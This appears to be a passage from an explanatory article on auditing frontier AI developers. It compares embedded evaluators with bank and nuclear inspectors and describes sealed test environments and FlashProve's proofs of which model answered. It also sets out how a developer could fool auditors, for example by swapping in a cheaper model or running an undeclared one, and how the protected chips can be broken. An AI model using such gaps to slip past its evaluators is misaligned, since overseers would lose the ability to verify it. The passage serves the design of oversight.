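Critics compared these terms with a promise that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators employee-like access. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, points out that OpenAI will select the staff Apollo speaks to and can withhold information for security or commercial reasons. Thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That is a serious gap, because an embedded evaluator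 is unusually well placed to check such commitments, which someone who can only question the model can't do at all.

### Bank examiners and resident nuclear inspectors

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, though according to Clubic, the company admits the comparison is imperfect. Those examiners and the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants have powers that no AI evaluator has.

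| | US examiners of national banks | US resident nuclear inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath | Must get the same immediate access as a regular employee, and staff may not announce their arrival |
| Funding | Fees that the regulator charges banks | Mostly fees that the law requires from plant operators and other licence holders |
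| Secrecy | Findings are normally confidential, and revealing borrowers' names can be a crime | Reports are normally public, without sensitive security details |
| Sanctions | Fines, orders to change practices, removal of managers | Fines, orders to shut down a reactor |

The companies being inspected pay in both cases, but a bank can't dismiss its examiner or get a more lenient report by threatening to withhold the fee. METR, by contrast, works at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to let it in.

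In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier AI developer, and that large banks get whole teams of examiners. Six people will probably leave much unread, but a larger team can miss things too. JPMorgan had dozens of resident examiners in 2012, when traders in one of its London offices lost more than $6 billion. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left data on the unit out of routine reports, and that its main regulator did not grasp the size of the bets until newspapers wrote about them. The examiners had the power to ask for more information about the portfolio, but they did not know how much was missing.

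Examiners can also find a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. Those findings were confidential, so depositors could not act on them. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing every finding might cause a run on a bank that could have recovered. But when findings stay secret, outsiders cannot press a slow regulator to act on them.

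Inspectors may also grow too close to the company. In 2002 the official in charge of examining Riggs Bank in Washington left to work for the bank. Senate investigators later said he had acted more like an advocate for the bank than its regulator. Congress responded by making senior examiners wait a year before joining a bank they had supervised. No comparable federal rule covers AI evaluators, and the companies they examine have a lot of money. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to thezvi, and Goodfire turned it down.

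Nuclear inspectors failed for other reasons at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The government had inspectors based at the plant, but its nuclear regulator had let the operator postpone a shutdown for inspection, partly to spare it the cost, according to the regulator's own inspector general. The operator later accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the regulator, and paid $28 million. An AI company that gives evaluators false information would break a contract, but might not face a comparable penalty.

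### Sealed test environments

Technology can reduce the amount that an auditor and a developer have to trust each other. Suppose an auditor has 2,000 secret test questions and a developer has secret weights. The auditor doesn't want the developer to see the questions, because it could train the model to pass them. The developer doesn't want the weights to leave its control. A *trusted execution environment*, a protected area inside a computer chip, lets them run the test anyway:

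1. They agree on a small program that will put the questions to the model and count the failures, and both inspect its code.
2. The developer loads the program into the protected area, which the computer's owner normally can't read or alter.
3. The chip calculates a hash of the program and signs it with a key built in by the manufacturer. Both sides check that it matches the program they agreed on.
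4. The auditor sends in the questions and the developer sends in the weights, each encrypted so that only that program can read them.
5. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed result, such as "37 failures out of 2,000", with a hash of the model it tested.

The result is only as reliable as the chip. In 2025, researchers extracted secret keys from widely used protected chips with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Their attack required physical access to the computer, which a developer has if it owns the data centre. The auditor could run the test in a third party's building instead. A sealed environment works better for tests with a fixed set of questions than for open-ended investigation, in which the auditor wants to read odd answers and follow them up.

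### Proving which model answered

A good test result is of little use if the developer tests one model and gives its customers another. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that can prove that a particular model produced a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that Anthropic built it with researchers at the universities EPFL and MIT, and the company StarkWare.

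The developer first publishes a *commitment*, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights that does not reveal them. To prove that a reply came from that model, the developer's computer turns the model's calculation into a set of equations that all hold only if the computer carried out every step correctly with those weights. The auditor's software checks the equations at random points instead of repeating the whole calculation. The points are chosen so that a mistake anywhere, or the use of another model, would almost certainly make the check fail.

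Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta. Preparing the commitment, which covers roughly 16 million requests, took about 39 minutes. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in around 20 seconds. Producing proofs, however, takes 70 to 95 times the computing needed to run the model.

A developer would need to prove only a random sample of its replies. Suppose it secretly uses a cheaper model for 1 percent of requests, and an auditor picks 500 past replies at random and demands proof of which model produced each one. The auditor has a 99 percent chance of picking at least one substituted reply. If those 500 came from 500,000 requests, the proofs would add less than 10 percent to the developer's computing costs. This works only if the developer can't predict which replies the auditor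 will choose.

FlashProve can't yet do this for most commercial services. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists its limits. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. It works only with models called mixture-of-experts, which use a fraction of their parameters for each token. It covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always gives the same answer to the same input, whereas most services add some randomness. It hides the weights but not the model's architecture, which Anthropic doesn't disclose even to METR. The time taken to produce a proof might also reveal information about the weights.

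A longer-range version would still have missed the dropped page at the benefits agency, because it would prove only that the tested model had calculated correctly from the file it was given, and that file was incomplete.

### Neither tool finds an undeclared system

Suppose a developer declares Model A, tests it in a sealed environment and proves a random sample of its replies. The developer's staff also use an undeclared Model B for research. Nobody has a commitment for Model B, and the auditor can't demand proofs of replies it doesn't know about. Model A would still pass every check, and the auditor could truthfully report this.

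International nuclear inspectors once had the same difficulty. Before 1991 they regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at the same site. The International Atomic Energy Agency later adopted a stronger model agreement, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in countries that accept it. An AI auditor looking for Model B would also need evidence from outside the declared system, such as staff interviews or records of all the company's computing. If the declared models account for only 70 percent of the chips in use, the auditor can ask what the other 30 percent are doing.

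### Questions to ask about a confidential audit

The first question about a review of a confidential system is who chose its scope. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report, and called the review relatively lightweight. They could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the evidence it gave, but not whether it had left evidence out. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's current assignment there is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed.

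Readers of an evaluation also need to know who paid for it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no compensation for its assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. By contrast, Anthropic will directly fund its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, which is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. The two companies also run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that evaluators have published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

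Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but the managers who sell its AI services would still prefer to keep Anthropic happy. Anthropic says that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither source exists yet. A levy on all large developers, with an independent body choosing the evaluators, would bring the funding closer to the bank model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also says that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

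A company can withhold the most important evidence from a published assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In METR's pilot, by contrast, readers could see most of what mattered.

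Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they have to take its word. A second evaluator could examine the same evidence and say whether it agreed with METR, without publishing the details.

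The assessment was still useful because correcting Anthropic's public claim required seeing the private version too. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

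Finally, a reader should ask who approved the text. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June post about GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR said so at the top. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but asked for no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A veto can affect a report even if the company never uses it, because the evaluators know about it as they write.
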